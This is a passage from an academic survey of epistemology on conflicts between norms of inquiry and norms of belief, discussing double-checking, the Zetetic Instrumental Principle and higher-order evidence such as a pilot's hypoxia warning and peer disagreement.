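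The ignorance norm is attractive if the goal of inquiry is knowledge, since someone who knows the answer has already reached that goal. Beddor argues in *Inquiry beyond knowledge* that this goal is in tension with the popular view that knowledge doesn't require absolute certainty. He proposes instead that inquiry aims to maximize the epistemic value of our credences. Falbo (2023) reports in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* that, on Beddor's preferred version, only a credence of 1 has the greatest possible value. Someone who knows the answer but is only 98 percent confident of it would then still have a reason to inquire.

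### Checking a locked door

Suppose that Ruth is leaving home for two weeks. She remembers locking the front door ten minutes ago, and her evidence makes it 98 percent likely that the door is locked. By the cautious juror's threshold of 90 percent, she ought to believe that it is. But walking back takes only a minute, and a burglary would be a disaster, so it seems that she also ought to check. Let B stand for her believing that the door is locked, I for her inquiring into whether it is, and O for "Ruth ought to make it the case that":

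- O(B), because of her evidence
- O(I), because checking is cheap and an unlocked door would be very bad
- O(not both B and I), by DBI

Ruth can meet any two of these requirements but not all three. If she goes back while still believing the door is locked, she violates DBI. If she suspends judgment first, she goes against her evidence. If she keeps her belief and drives away, she fails to check. If inquiring involves suspending judgment, as Friedman holds, the second requirement is also a requirement to suspend.

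Friedman doesn't think that DBI makes double-checking irrational. She says a fully rational double-checker drops her belief before reopening the question, usually by suspending judgment. Friedman also assumes that if a person ought not to believe an answer while inquiring into the question, and she ought to inquire, then she ought not to believe the answer. This would explain why many philosophers think that people in high-stakes cases shouldn't believe the answers their evidence supports. For example, a surgeon about to operate ought to look further into the details, so she ought not to have settled them yet. Likewise, Ruth ought to check, so she ought not to believe that the door is locked, and the first requirement is false.

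But the same kind of reasoning also works in the other direction. If Ruth ought not to believe and inquire at the same time, and she ought to believe, then she ought not to inquire. DBI doesn't favor either conclusion, so Friedman needs some other reason to think that the duty to inquire takes priority.

High stakes might give Ruth a reason to suspend judgment. If a false belief were 99 times as bad as a true one is good, her threshold would be 99 percent, and the threshold rule alone would require her to suspend. But high stakes don't explain every case of checking. If the house contains little of value but Ruth is still on the doorstep, checking is worth doing because she only has to push the handle. It is hard to see why being close to the handle should make it wrong for her to believe that the door is locked.

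The alternative is to reject DBI and let Ruth believe and check at the same time. Flamini, in *On instrumental zetetic normativity*, lists Archer, Falbo, Raleigh and Woodard among the many philosophers who think that people can genuinely inquire without suspending judgment, as when they double-check. Archer, Falbo and Woodard also hold that inquiry aims at epistemic improvement, which includes more than gaining knowledge. On this view, Ruth could benefit from checking by becoming surer of what she already believes.

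The Morse examples don't refute this. The Morses who aren't inquiring are completely convinced that they know who did it and have no use for more evidence, whereas Ruth has a little doubt and would like to get rid of it. Friedman herself says that belief is compatible with doubt. If so, it is unclear why it would be wrong for a believer with some doubt left to ask the question again.

Ordinary speech doesn't settle the matter. "The door is locked, but I wonder whether it is locked" sounds just as bad as the sentence about Morse, while "I think I locked it, but let me check" sounds fine. Of a similar example, "I believe Alice left for the day, but let me check", Friedman suggests that "believe" may be a hedge, and points out that the second half describes an action rather than an attitude such as wondering. She may be right, but the first two sentences could equally sound bad because flatly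 asserting something suggests that one has no doubts about it.

Flamini gives a more extreme example. A surgeon is certain that she must remove her patient's left kidney and fully understands why, but professional rules require her to double-check the file, and she will lose her job if she doesn't. Flamini thinks she ought to inquire, even though she has no epistemic reason to. He acknowledges that a follower of Friedman would deny that this is a genuine inquiry, and the surgeon does look rather like Morse if she reads the file only to keep her job. Ruth is a better counterexample because she cares about what she will find.

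Friedman could also say that Ruth is asking a different question. DBI allows a believer to collect evidence for other purposes, such as convincing a stubborn friend, and to inquire into closely related questions, such as whether more evidence exists. So perhaps Ruth may keep her belief and inquire only into whether her memory is accurate. But we could redescribe nearly any double-check this way, and then DBI would hardly ever require anyone to suspend judgment.

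Rejecting DBI seems the better solution because it leaves Ruth's other two requirements in place and fits what people who check their doors apparently do.

### Counting windows

*The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (Friedman 2020) presents the second clash. In its example, someone in the window business needs to find out by the end of the day how many windows the Chrysler Building in Manhattan has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts them, concentrating for an hour. In that time she could learn a great deal about the people around her, or draw endless conclusions from what she already knows. If she saw someone walking a dog on her way there, she could spend the hour concluding that the animal was not a peacock, a polar bear or an earthworm. But if she did much of this, she would lose count.

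She seems right to ignore all this evidence. Friedman explains why with the Zetetic Instrumental Principle (ZIP):

- **ZIP:** If one wants to figure out the answer to a question, one ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out.

The norms that seem to conflict with ZIP are familiar ones about forming beliefs. According to the permissive norm, a person who has excellent evidence for something *may* form the belief that it is true. According to the strict norm, she *ought* to. Friedman also discusses parallel norms about coming to know what one is in a position to know. Suppose that a man in a red scarf is standing nearby, in plain view, and let p be the proposition that his scarf is red. Then:

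1. The woman wants to figure out how many windows there are, so by ZIP she ought to take the necessary means.
2. Staying focused on the count is now a necessary means.
3. She can't stay focused on the count and form the belief that p at the same time.
4. If a person ought to do one thing and can't do another thing along with it, she may not do the other thing.
5. So she may not form the belief that p now.
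6. She has excellent evidence for p, so by the permissive norm she may form the belief that p now.

The last two lines contradict each other, but the woman doesn't have to break a rule, because she can ignore the scarf without violating the permissive norm. Friedman describes the problem as one of whether the norms are coherent, not whether people can comply with them. With the strict norm, line 6 becomes "she ought to form the belief that p now", and she then has two requirements she can't both meet.

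The third premise depends on human limitations. Friedman grants that people can take in some of their surroundings while they count, and that a creature with far greater mental powers might be able to take in everything. She thinks that for people like us, there is always some point at which learning more would spoil the count.

The conflict might ease if the norms of belief covered only which beliefs to have, not which to form, since having a belief about the scarf need not distract anyone. But the strict version would then require the woman to have a belief that ZIP forbids her to form. Friedman finds even the permissive version uncomfortable, because it lets a person have a belief that she may not acquire.

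### Ignoring a question is not suspending judgment

ZIP forbids the woman to form a belief about the scarf, but it doesn't require her to suspend judgment about it. If she never notices the man, she has no attitude toward the question, like the readers who had never thought about de Gaulle's walk. Suspending judgment would itself distract her, because on most accounts she would have to consider the color of the scarf, and on Friedman's she would have to take some interest in it. So the conflict, if there is one, is between a requirement to believe and a requirement not to believe, and it doesn't involve suspension. It doesn't arise if people have a duty to believe only what they have considered, as Tucker holds.

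Some side questions catch a person's attention. In *Inquiry and the epistemic*, Thorstad describes a detective, Holmes, who is interviewing a witness to a murder when he notices a bird flying strangely outside the window. Holmes, an amateur ornithologist, is curious about the cause. If he keeps listening to the witness and leaves the bird for later, he is putting off judgment, which McGrath calls suspension.

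Even so, Holmes faces no clear conflict with his evidence, because he hasn't yet watched the bird long enough to know why it is flying strangely. If he had watched it long enough for the answer to be obvious, forming the belief would take hardly any more attention, and the interview would give him little reason not to form it. Focusing on one question mostly requires people to avoid considering or investigating other questions, and seldom requires them to suspend judgment about something they have considered and have strong evidence for.

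### Norms with a condition attached

Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that the strict norm needs revising even if we ignore inquiry. People often have excellent evidence for many propositions at once, but they can't form all of the beliefs at the same moment. The strict norm therefore makes impossible demands on someone who isn't counting anything. It would also oblige her to fill her mind with trivial consequences of what she knows. Haziza proposes a conditional norm instead:

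- If one has excellent evidence for p, then one ought to make it the case that, if one takes a doxastic attitude toward p, one judges that p.

This separates what to believe from what to take a stand on. The woman outside Grand Central can comply by taking no attitude toward the scarf, or by stopping if she has started to form one. If she can't stop, ZIP doesn't require her to, provided that people ought to do only what they can. Haziza adds the same condition to the permissive norm, which then doesn't cover whether she may take an attitude in the first place.

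Friedman raises a difficulty for views on which forming a well-supported belief can be impermissible. Suppose you should be working out your share of a restaurant bill, but you eavesdrop and learn that someone at the next table had 28 people over for Thanksgiving. You now know this, so your belief is presumably justified. If justified beliefs are always permissible to form, you were permitted to form this one, even though ZIP forbade it.

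Haziza replies that forming a belief can be impermissible even though having it is fine. If a student breaks the rules by taking a selfie during an exam, it doesn't follow that he may not keep the picture. Likewise, if you think about the Thanksgiving party again after paying the bill, you should still believe what you heard, because your evidence supports it. This seems right, since nothing is wrong with what you learned even though you chose a bad time to listen.

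The conditional norm deals well with side questions, but it doesn't help Ruth, because she is thinking about whether the door is locked. If suspension is a doxastic attitude and she adopts it before checking, she violates Haziza's norm by taking an attitude toward a well-supported proposition without judging that it is true.

### The form of ZIP and the source of reasons

Others object to ZIP because wanting an answer doesn't by itself seem to create a duty to find it. Flamini gives the example of someone who wants to know how to kill a business partner and hide the body. In *An Instrumentalist Unification of Zetetic and Epistemic Reasons*, Steglich-Petersen imagines wanting, for no good reason, to know how many blades of grass are on his lawn.

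One solution is to give ZIP a wide scope. It would then require a person either to take the necessary means or to stop wanting the answer, so the woman could satisfy it by losing interest in the windows. Friedman replies that people in cases like this have excellent reason to want the answer, so they can't properly escape the requirement by giving up their goal and still ought to take the means. This seems right about the woman, who needs the number for her work.

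Domínguez, in *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, mentions another criticism of ZIP's form, that it is an "anankastic" conditional, one that states what is necessary for a goal. "If you want to catch the last ferry, you ought to leave now" can be true even if you ought to stay to help someone. If we read ZIP this way, the first premise doesn't follow from the woman's wanting the answer and has to rest on her reasons for wanting it. Domínguez accepts ZIP as stated for most of his argument, and mainly objects to treating it as epistemic.

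Steglich-Petersen replaces ZIP with a principle about reasons. If you have a reason to figure out the answer to a question, then you have a reason to do anything that has some probability of helping. The strength of this second reason depends on that probability and on the strength of your reason to figure out the answer.

Steglich-Petersen applies the principle to beliefs as well as actions. Suppose that the Chrysler Building has 3,862 windows. Believing that it does is what having the right answer consists in, not just a step toward it, much as jogging is a way of exercising. So a reason to figure out the number can also be a reason to believe that it is 3,862. Before the count, the reason to believe this is very weak, because the evidence makes any particular number unlikely, and the reason to count is much stronger. After the count, the reason to believe the result is strong. He concludes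 that epistemic reasons for belief are just one kind of reason for inquiry.

Weighing reasons then resolves the clash. The woman's evidence may make it very likely that more men than women have walked past in the last ten seconds. But she has little or no reason to care whether this is true, and so little or no reason to believe it. Her reason to keep counting easily outweighs any reason she has to form the belief.

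One objection is that, on this account, someone with no reason to care whether p is true has no epistemic reason to believe p, however strong her evidence. Steglich-Petersen asks how evidence could favor a belief by making it likely to be true if there is no reason to have a true belief on the matter. Evidentialists can answer that it is enough for the belief to fit the evidence. They have a good case, because otherwise there would be nothing wrong with considering a trivial question, having conclusive evidence, and still suspending judgment.

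Flamini thinks the account also gives people too many reasons. It implies that if you promised a diabetic friend that you would find out how much sugar would kill her, you would have some reason to carry out lethal experiments on other people with diabetes. Steglich-Petersen accepts that there can be such reasons, though other considerations massively outweigh them. Flamini prefers a principle on which a reason to figure out an answer is a reason to take means to it, but not necessarily a reason to take each particular means. His principle doesn't imply that reasons to inquire are also reasons to believe, so it doesn't support Steglich-Petersen's unification.

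### Different questions or different kinds of norms

Thorstad thinks ZIP and the norms of belief are in tension but don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. He compares them with norms for decisions. A lifeguard sees a dozen swimmers caught in a riptide and at once decides to save the nearest. She is right to decide quickly, but she forms the wrong intention, because she could have seen that another swimmer was in more danger and ought to be saved first.

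Conversely, if Holmes ignored the witness and watched the bird, he would be inquiring badly, but his beliefs about the bird could be rational. Thorstad points out that evidentialists such as Feldman never meant to offer norms of inquiry. On this reading, evidentialism doesn't support the sixth line of the argument about the windows, because it implies only that the woman may believe the scarf is red, not that she may stop counting to form that belief.

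Falbo doubts that we can keep the two kinds of norm apart in this way. Her example is Enzo, a rude scientist whose colleagues dislike him. He is so insecure that he can do good research only if he believes he is the friendliest person in the lab. If norms of inquiry also apply to having beliefs, they may favor this belief, even though his evidence plainly rules it out. Thorstad could reply that it may be a good research strategy for Enzo to make himself believe this, but that the belief itself is irrational.

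Falbo's own solution is to treat norms of inquiry as practical. Someone who shops for a gourmet dinner has a gastronomic goal, but we don't need a gastronomic kind of normativity to explain why he ought to go to the grocery store. Likewise, she argues, a norm doesn't become epistemic just because following it helps people reach an epistemic goal. Otherwise, as Sophie Horowitz points out, hungry inquirers would have epistemic reasons to eat sandwiches. Christoph Kelp thinks inquiry is special because no one can inquire without trying to settle a question, while people can go shopping for all sorts of reasons. Falbo replies that chess, baseball and Pokémon also have built-in aims, and we shouldn't say each has its own kind of normativity.

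Flamini reaches a similar conclusion about *duties* to inquire. He accepts that people can have epistemic reasons to inquire, since knowledge is epistemically better than ignorance. But these reasons don't give anyone a duty to look up the recipe for carbonara. A chef in a restaurant that specializes in carbonara has that duty entirely because of the job.

Domínguez compares two people to show what would follow if ZIP were an epistemic norm. Erika has nothing to do and looks up whether the local cinema is showing her favorite film tonight. She reads on a reliable website that it is, and believes it. Eric does the same, but he is a real estate agent who should be checking a property for problems before his clients arrive. If ZIP is an epistemic norm, Eric's judgment is epistemically impermissible and Erika's is not, although they have the same evidence. Domínguez thinks the two cases differ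 only in practical ways. This is right about Eric's belief, since the only thing wrong with it is when he formed it.

If these philosophers are right, the woman counting windows is in much the same position as Sally, the wife who is better off not believing what her evidence supports. A practical requirement may conflict with an epistemic norm, but the epistemic norms don't conflict with each other.

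### Friedman's case for revising the norms of belief

Friedman gives several reasons to resist the suggestion that ZIP is practical. ZIP is about how to get from ignorance to knowledge, which seems to be an epistemic matter if anything is. It is an instrumental norm, but many philosophers think the norms of belief are instrumental too, because following the evidence is a means to the truth. Friedman also asks why epistemologists should care so much about the moment when a person forms a belief and so little about everything the person did to reach that point. And if the norms of belief aren't norms for inquirers, it is unclear why anyone should follow them. Finally, if ZIP were practical, practical norms would regularly forbid people to form beliefs that epistemic norms permit, and would therefore have a great deal of influence over what people should believe and when.

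Friedman therefore leans toward rejecting both the permissive norm and the strict one. People would often, but not always, be permitted to believe what their evidence supports. Forming a belief on excellent evidence, or even gaining knowledge, could be an epistemic mistake. Friedman admits that this is awkward, because the diner who learns about the Thanksgiving party must either have knowledge without justification or have been epistemically wrong to form a justified belief. People could also lack permission to form some beliefs that no epistemic norm prohibits.

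Her proposal could also help Ruth, an advantage she doesn't mention. If people are required to believe what their evidence supports only when believing it would serve their inquiries, Ruth isn't required to believe that the door is locked while she ought to be checking it. Thorstad's view doesn't help her in this way. He can say that Ruth's belief and her inquiry are each rational by their own standards, but DBI would still forbid her to combine them.

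But Friedman's revision is a drastic way to solve these problems. Ruth's case requires it only if she can't rationally check the door while believing that it is locked, and the arguments for DBI don't establish that she can't. Haziza's norm allows the woman counting windows to ignore the man in the scarf without making what she should believe about him depend on her other inquiries.

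## Doubting one's own reasoning

Ruth's reason to check her door is practical, so an evidentialist can say that it has no bearing on what she should believe. That reply is harder to give when the reason is evidence that one has been thinking badly. In *Beginning in Wonder*, Lord and Sylvan (2024) describe a pilot, Anjali, who does some easy arithmetic in flight and correctly concludes that she has enough fuel to reach her destination. Air traffic control then tells her that flying conditions make it 75 percent likely that she has hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that severely impairs people's arithmetic.

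Anjali's fuel figures are first-order evidence because they bear on whether there is enough fuel. The warning is higher-order evidence, which bears on how well a person has reasoned or what her evidence supports. It doesn't suggest that there is less fuel in the tank, but ignoring it would seem reckless.

Let B stand for her believing that there is enough fuel, and S for her suspending judgment about whether her evidence sufficiently supports that belief. With R again for "rationality requires that", three claims generate the clash:

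- R(B), because her figures entail that there is enough fuel
- R(S), because she may well have got the arithmetic wrong
- R(not both B and S), because it seems incoherent to believe something while being unsure whether one's evidence supports it

Anjali can meet any two of these requirements but not all three. If she trusts her calculation, she ignores the warning. If she suspends judgment on both questions, she fails to believe what her evidence entails. If she keeps her belief while doubting that her evidence supports it, she is incoherent.

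Her belief would be about the fuel and her suspension about her evidence, so she could have both. The clash therefore depends on the third claim, which is a wide-scope requirement and so doesn't determine whether she should give up the belief or the suspension.

### What the warning is evidence of

Perhaps the warning simply makes it less likely that there is enough fuel, so that her evidence as a whole no longer supports her belief. This is how evidence about faulty eyesight works. In an example from Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, you are 50 percent confident that the wall in the next room is red (W). You go in, and it looks red to you (A). Then you learn that your color vision is no better than chance in these conditions (D). Your credences before you entered the room would have been something like this:

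- Cr(W) = 0.5
- Cr(W | A) = high
- Cr(W | A and D) = 0.5

The standard rule for updating credences is conditionalization. When you learn something, you adopt the credence you already had on the supposition that it was true. Following this rule returns your credence to 0.5 once you learn about your eyesight.

Schoenfield compares this with a version of the hypoxia case in which a pilot starts out 50 percent confident that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles (L). She reads her gauges (E), reasons correctly and becomes confident that she does. Ground control then tells her that she has hypoxia and that pilots with hypoxia do no better than chance with such evidence (H). But before takeoff, she had no reason to think that the state of her brain would affect what the gauge readings show about the fuel:

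- Cr(L | E) = high
- Cr(L | E and H) = high

By conditionalization, she should stay confident. If she ought to return to 0.5, as many philosophers think, some other rule must explain why.

Anjali could treat her conclusion as the reading of an unreliable instrument. Suppose she started out 50 percent confident, pilots with hypoxia get such sums right half the time, and healthy pilots always get them right. She should then be 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 62.5 percent confident that she has enough fuel, well below the cautious juror's threshold of 90 percent. But she gets this result by setting aside the figures that entail the answer. Anyone who thinks she should give up her belief has to explain why she should set them aside.

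### Letting the doubt defeat the belief

Richard Feldman's solution is to deny that Anjali's evidence still requires her to believe that there is enough fuel. In 2005 he argued that people ought to "respect the evidence", which means believing something when, and only when, their evidence indicates that the evidence supports that belief. One consequence, which Hazlett calls Feldman's principle in *Higher-Order Epistemic Attitudes and Intellectual Humility*, is that if you suspend judgment about whether it is reasonable for you to believe something, you ought to suspend judgment about the thing itself.

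The principle is too strong as it stands. Hazlett imagines an expert logician, Anne, who deduces that Aristotle is mortal from the facts that he is a man and all men are mortal. She then panics for no good reason and comes to doubt that her belief is reasonable. Surely her panic doesn't oblige her to suspend judgment about whether Aristotle is mortal. Hazlett therefore limits the principle to people whose doubts are reasonable, as Anjali's are.

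Evidentialists don't have to accept even the limited principle. They hold that a person's total evidence settles what she should believe, but this leaves open how it does so when part of the evidence is about the rest. Feldman defends his view by noting that it would be odd to believe "p, but my evidence doesn't support p". Nobody could know this, because if it were true, it would be unreasonable to believe p. Hazlett replies that this argument doesn't apply to people who are merely unsure what their evidence supports, because "p, but I suspend judgment about whether my evidence supports p" could be both true and reasonably believed. He finds the same distinction in Roderick Chisholm, who thought it unreasonable to proceed if you believe you aren't justified, but not if you merely lack the belief that you are.

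In *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, Conee (2021) argues more directly that reasonable belief must take account of everything a person knows about her access to the truth, including evidence that she is bad at judging the matter. If you learn that the lighting is misleading, the look of a wall no longer justifies a belief about its color. The warning is likewise a defeater for Anjali's belief, a consideration that removes or weakens her justification. But it isn't evidence that she has too little fuel, so she should neither believe nor disbelieve that she has enough.

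Conee defends this against an objection from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. Suppose a chart sets out the correct rule for belief by listing the right attitude for every situation. While you are looking at the entry for your own situation, a trustworthy oracle tells you that it is wrong. If such testimony always defeats justification, the listed attitude isn't justified. So it seems that no correct rule could allow higher-order evidence to defeat belief at every level.

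Conee answers that hearing the oracle is part of your situation, so a correct rule already takes it into account. Suppose you had just enough evidence for belief. If the chart says "believe", the oracle's denial defeats your belief, so a correct chart would have said "withhold". If the chart says "withhold", the oracle's denial does not weaken your evidence for believing, so a correct chart would have said "believe". Either way, the oracle is right and the chart is wrong. The objection assumes, without argument, that the chart's entry could be correct while a trustworthy oracle denies it.

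In a second objection, a trustworthy source tells someone that a drug makes *any* attitude she takes toward a forecast of rain almost certainly unjustified. Conee thinks this testimony is too indiscriminate and mysterious to defeat anything, so the listener may go on believing the forecast. If the source adds that belief is especially likely to be unjustified, her belief is defeated and she should withhold judgment. No further testimony can take away her justification for withholding, because it rests only on her having no undefeated reason to believe or disbelieve that it will rain, not on support for any proposition.

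This gives Anjali something she can always do, but it depends on Conee's minimal conception of withholding, which is not judging a proposition one has considered. Conee also accepts that someone could be justified in withholding judgment and justified in believing that her withholding is unjustified. He thinks she would only find her position strange, because she would still have no basis for judging whether it will rain. That is plausible, but it means that doubts about whether an attitude is justified don't always make it wrong to have that attitude.

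### Believing while unsure whether the belief is rational

Alternatively, it may be rational for Anjali to believe that there is enough fuel while doubting that her evidence supports this. Lasonen-Aarnio goes further in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, arguing that there are no "enkratic" requirements on rational belief. Such requirements forbid people to have attitudes that they believe they aren't permitted to have, and a person who violates one is "akratic". If Lasonen-Aarnio is right, it is hard to see why Anjali, who is only unsure about her evidence, should be forbidden to believe.

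Her argument starts from the evidentialist idea that a rational attitude to a proposition matches how probable the evidence makes it. Evidence can mislead about what it supports, just as it can about whether a glass contains gin or petrol. So it might make p likely and also make it likely that the evidence does not make p likely. Someone who believed both p and that her evidence does not make p likely would be akratic, but she would be following her evidence perfectly.

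Adding a condition to evidentialism doesn't obviously avoid this. Suppose you may believe p if and only if p is likely enough on your evidence and the probability that it *isn't* likely enough is no more than 0.5. If p is likely enough and this second probability is 0.3, you may believe p. But your evidence could be misleading about the second probability too, and make it 95 percent likely that it is above 0.5. You may then believe both p and that you may not believe p. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the same problem arises for a wide range of theories, because almost any theory allows justified false beliefs about whether its conditions hold.

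She still has to explain why akratic people seem irrational. She says they show bad dispositions, which lead them to respond wrongly to a special class of conclusive and conspicuous reasons. A pilot who kept trusting her arithmetic after a hypoxia warning would presumably also trust it when it was wrong, so we can criticize her for this even if her belief fits her evidence. *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, 2021) also defends akratic states.

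This resembles Feldman and Conee's treatment of the vain physicist. They criticize him as an inquirer but accept his belief. However, the physicist never heard the objection to his theory, whereas Anjali has heard and understood the warning. If she says "There's enough fuel, but I can't tell whether my figures show that there is", the fault seems to lie in what she believes now, not only in how she would behave on other flights.

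In *A Dilemma for Higher-Level Suspension*, Tal tries to explain what is wrong with holding a belief while suspending judgment about whether it is rational. Someone in this position has serious doubts about her belief, so she needs some justification for keeping it rather than taking another attitude. If she has one, she is committed to considering the belief rational, which conflicts with her suspending judgment on that question. If she doesn't, the belief is arbitrary, and so irrational, from her own point of view.

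Anjali might reply that she keeps her belief because of the fuel figures, and that relying on them doesn't commit her to any view about her own rationality. This would be a fair answer from a pilot who had never asked whether her belief was rational. Hazlett points out that even Feldman doesn't require people to have a justified belief that each of their beliefs is justified. But Anjali has asked, and since she is unsure whether she did the sum correctly, she can hardly defend her belief by appealing to it.

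### An ideal that has to give way

In *Higher Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) suggests that when people have evidence that their own thinking is malfunctioning, the most rational response can violate some epistemic ideal. In his best-known example, he volunteers for an experiment on a drug that makes people much worse at simple logic puzzles. He sips some coffee, then does a practice puzzle in which all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that his coffee contained the drug, and his confidence in his answer drops sharply.

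The drop seems rational, but it means he is no longer confident of something that follows from the premises by elementary logic. On Christensen's view, all three demands on Anjali can remain ideals. Her best response may be to suspend judgment about the fuel, even though she will then fall short of the ideal of believing what her evidence entails.

If the ideals are strict requirements, Anjali violates one whatever she does, and her situation is an epistemic dilemma. But Knoks, in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, proposes reading Christensen as rejecting the usual assumption that the requirements of rationality are strict. One ideal could then give way to another, as a promise to meet a friend gives way when someone needs an ambulance. If Anjali suspended judgment, she would be doing everything she ought to do, although her response would be less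 than ideal.

This explains why it seems regrettable that Anjali gives up a correct conclusion she reached by good reasoning. But perhaps it is regrettable only because the warning was misleading, just as it is regrettable when a misleading witness leads a sensible juror astray. The juror doesn't violate any ideal of rationality by believing the witness. Christensen needs logic to have a special status that other evidence lacks, so that failing to believe what one's premises entail is always a rational imperfection. He also can't blame Anjali's predicament on human weakness alone, because in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* Christensen (2007) raises the possibility that even a cognitively perfect agent might be uncertain of its own perfection.

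### A direct reason to suspend

Misleading lighting means the look of a wall is no longer a good guide to its color, but hypoxia can't change what follows from Anjali's fuel figures. In an earlier paper, *Suspension, Higher-Order Evidence, and Defeat*, Lord and Sylvan argue that higher-order evidence typically leaves first-order support intact and directly provides a reason to suspend judgment. In Anjali's case, this reason outweighs her reasons to believe.

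The proposal requires them to deny that a person always has decisive reason to believe what her evidence entails. They point out that Schroeder and other defenders of pragmatic encroachment, who think that practical stakes can affect whether a belief is justified, already deny this. If we drop the assumption, Anjali's figures can entail that there is enough fuel without requiring her to believe it. The first of the three claims is then false, and she can meet the other two by suspending judgment about both the fuel and her evidence.

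An evidentialist may say that Anjali's *total* evidence supports suspension. Lord and Sylvan reply that this needs an explanation, since the warning doesn't make it less probable that there is enough fuel. They explain it by what suspension does. Lord's questioning attitude, which keeps a person looking for the answer, makes sense for Anjali if she may have got the sum wrong and needs to know the result.

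Lord and Sylvan don't explain why this reason is stronger than evidence that guarantees the truth of her conclusion. They say they are only trying to identify the reasons involved, not to provide a general theory of how much reasons weigh. This leaves a gap in their account similar to the one they find in the appeal to total evidence. Their account still improves on that appeal by explaining how Anjali's figures can keep their full force while she is required to suspend judgment. If she put on an oxygen mask, recovered and redid the sum, her reason to suspend would go away, and she could believe what her figures had supported all along.

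In the later paper, Lord and Sylvan distinguish four ways of being neutral on a question:

- **Strongly closed-minded neutrality.** You treat your evidence as too weak for belief or disbelief, and you are disposed not to consider whether new information is relevant. Their example is a Buddhist who rejects metaphysical questions.
- **Weakly closed-minded neutrality.** You don't treat your evidence as sufficient, and you set the question aside for now, like a religious agnostic who might still change her mind.
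- **Weakly open-minded neutrality.** You are disposed to settle the question.
- **Strongly open-minded neutrality.** You only wonder about the question, in the sense of being responsive to reasons that bear on it. You aren't committed to any answer, or even to looking for one.

They think the third is right for Anjali, since she shouldn't rely on her sum but urgently needs to know whether she has enough fuel. The fourth matters if someone also casts doubt on her suspension. Suppose a reliable but fallible oracle falsely tells her that she lacks sufficient reason to suspend judgment. If the warning defeated her reasons for belief, the oracle's testimony should be able to defeat her reasons for suspending. This is a problem for Lord and Sylvan, who think most forms of suspension are commitments that people need reasons for, but not for Conee, who thinks withholding needs no positive justification.

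Lord and Sylvan answer that the oracle can defeat the first three kinds of neutrality but not the fourth, because wondering needs no reason. You could naturally say that you randomly wondered over breakfast whether the German philosopher Schelling was really an idealist, but it would be very odd to say that you randomly formed the belief that he wasn't. They infer that wondering, unlike belief, isn't subject to a norm against arbitrariness, and that epistemic rationality therefore never forbids it. You might have practical reasons not to think about a question, but they regard these as reasons for managing your attention.

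This alone doesn't avoid a dilemma. On their account, people can wonder about something they already believe, so permission to wonder doesn't settle whether Anjali may also believe that there is enough fuel. She avoids the dilemma only if she may wonder while having none of the other attitudes. That seems plausible if she has good reason to think each of them unjustified. But it amounts to saying that someone who has considered a question needn't take any stand on it, which is what Wagner suggested in reply to arguments for an impasse. This solution would be weaker if Feldman's principle also applied to suspension, as Alexander proposes, and if mere wondering counted as suspending.

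### Whether anyone has to give in to doubt

Schoenfield's *Deferring to Doubt* questions whether higher-order evidence requires any particular response. In an example adapted from Sophie Horowitz, a detective initially thinks two suspects are equally likely to be the jewel thief. After a night of studying the evidence, he correctly concludes that Lucy did it. His partner then tells him, truthfully, that his late-night reasoning has been no better than chance. He could reply that he got it right tonight if and only if Lucy is the thief, that the fingerprints and the letter show she is, and that he was therefore lucky enough to get it right even though he was tired.

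Many philosophers would rule out this reply with an "independence principle", which requires people to set aside the reasoning in question when they assess how reliable it was. It is hard to say when this is necessary. If you set aside everything that depends on inductive reasoning, you have no grounds left for believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, and few philosophers think you should give up that belief.

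David Christensen and Katia Vavova can naturally answer that the detective has a good independent reason to think he is *mistaken*, whereas someone who sets aside induction merely lacks an independent reason to think she is *right*. Schoenfield argues that this difference doesn't help a person decide what to do. If the detective is still relying on his reasoning, he has good grounds for thinking that Lucy did it and that he was lucky, so giving up his belief would be like deferring to someone with less evidence. If he has already set his reasoning aside, he has no grounds for the belief, and giving it up will look right whatever led him to set the reasoning aside. He has no neutral position from which to choose between relying on his reasoning and setting it aside.

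Schoenfield concludes that people may either keep their beliefs or give them up in response to higher-order evidence. Anjali would then be permitted to believe or to suspend judgment but not required to do either, so the clash would disappear.

That is a serious drawback, since it would allow a pilot with a credible hypoxia warning to go on believing her own arithmetic. Schoenfield grants that the distinction Christensen and Vavova draw could still be a truth about rationality, and doubts only that it can guide someone aiming at accuracy. Schoenfield also offers a way of thinking about the problem that favors suspension, which is to imagine designing a robot to explore Mars. If you thought the robot might do no better than chance at certain sums when its battery was low, you would program it to discard those results. An airline would have the same reason to train its pilots to discard sums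 they did when they were probably short of oxygen.

Anjali could object that the airline hasn't seen her calculation. But she knows that pilots whose sums are wrong would say the same just as confidently. She can follow a policy of discarding such sums, but not one of discarding only the bad ones. This doesn't refute Schoenfield, because Anjali can reject the policy if she still relies on her sum. But it gives a better reason for suspending judgment than the discomfort that, on Schoenfield's account, leads people to do so.

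### Disagreement between equally informed people

Disagreement can raise the same kind of doubt as a hypoxia warning, and it is much more common. Philosophers call two people "epistemic peers" on a question if they have equally good evidence about it and are equally good at assessing that evidence. Suppose Anjali is healthy, but her copilot, who is just as good at arithmetic, works from the same figures and concludes that the plane does *not* have enough fuel. The figures still entail that it does. But the copilot's answer gives Anjali reason to be unsure whether the figures support her belief, and it would still seem incoherent for her to keep that belief while she is unsure.

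As Hazlett explains, Feldman uses his principle to argue that peers who disagree should suspend judgment:

1. Their shared evidence justifies only one attitude toward the question, so they can't both be reasonable.
2. Neither can tell who has made the mistake, so each should suspend judgment about whether their own belief is reasonable.
3. By Feldman's principle, each should therefore suspend judgment about the question itself.

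Hazlett accepts the first two steps for the sake of argument but rejects the third. He thinks a person can keep her belief and still show intellectual humility by suspending judgment about whether it is reasonable. This view has some appeal in politics or religion, where dropping every controversial belief would leave people with few convictions. It is less appealing in the cockpit, because if Anjali admits that her belief may be unreasonable but still believes there is enough fuel, she has no reason to look for somewhere to land.

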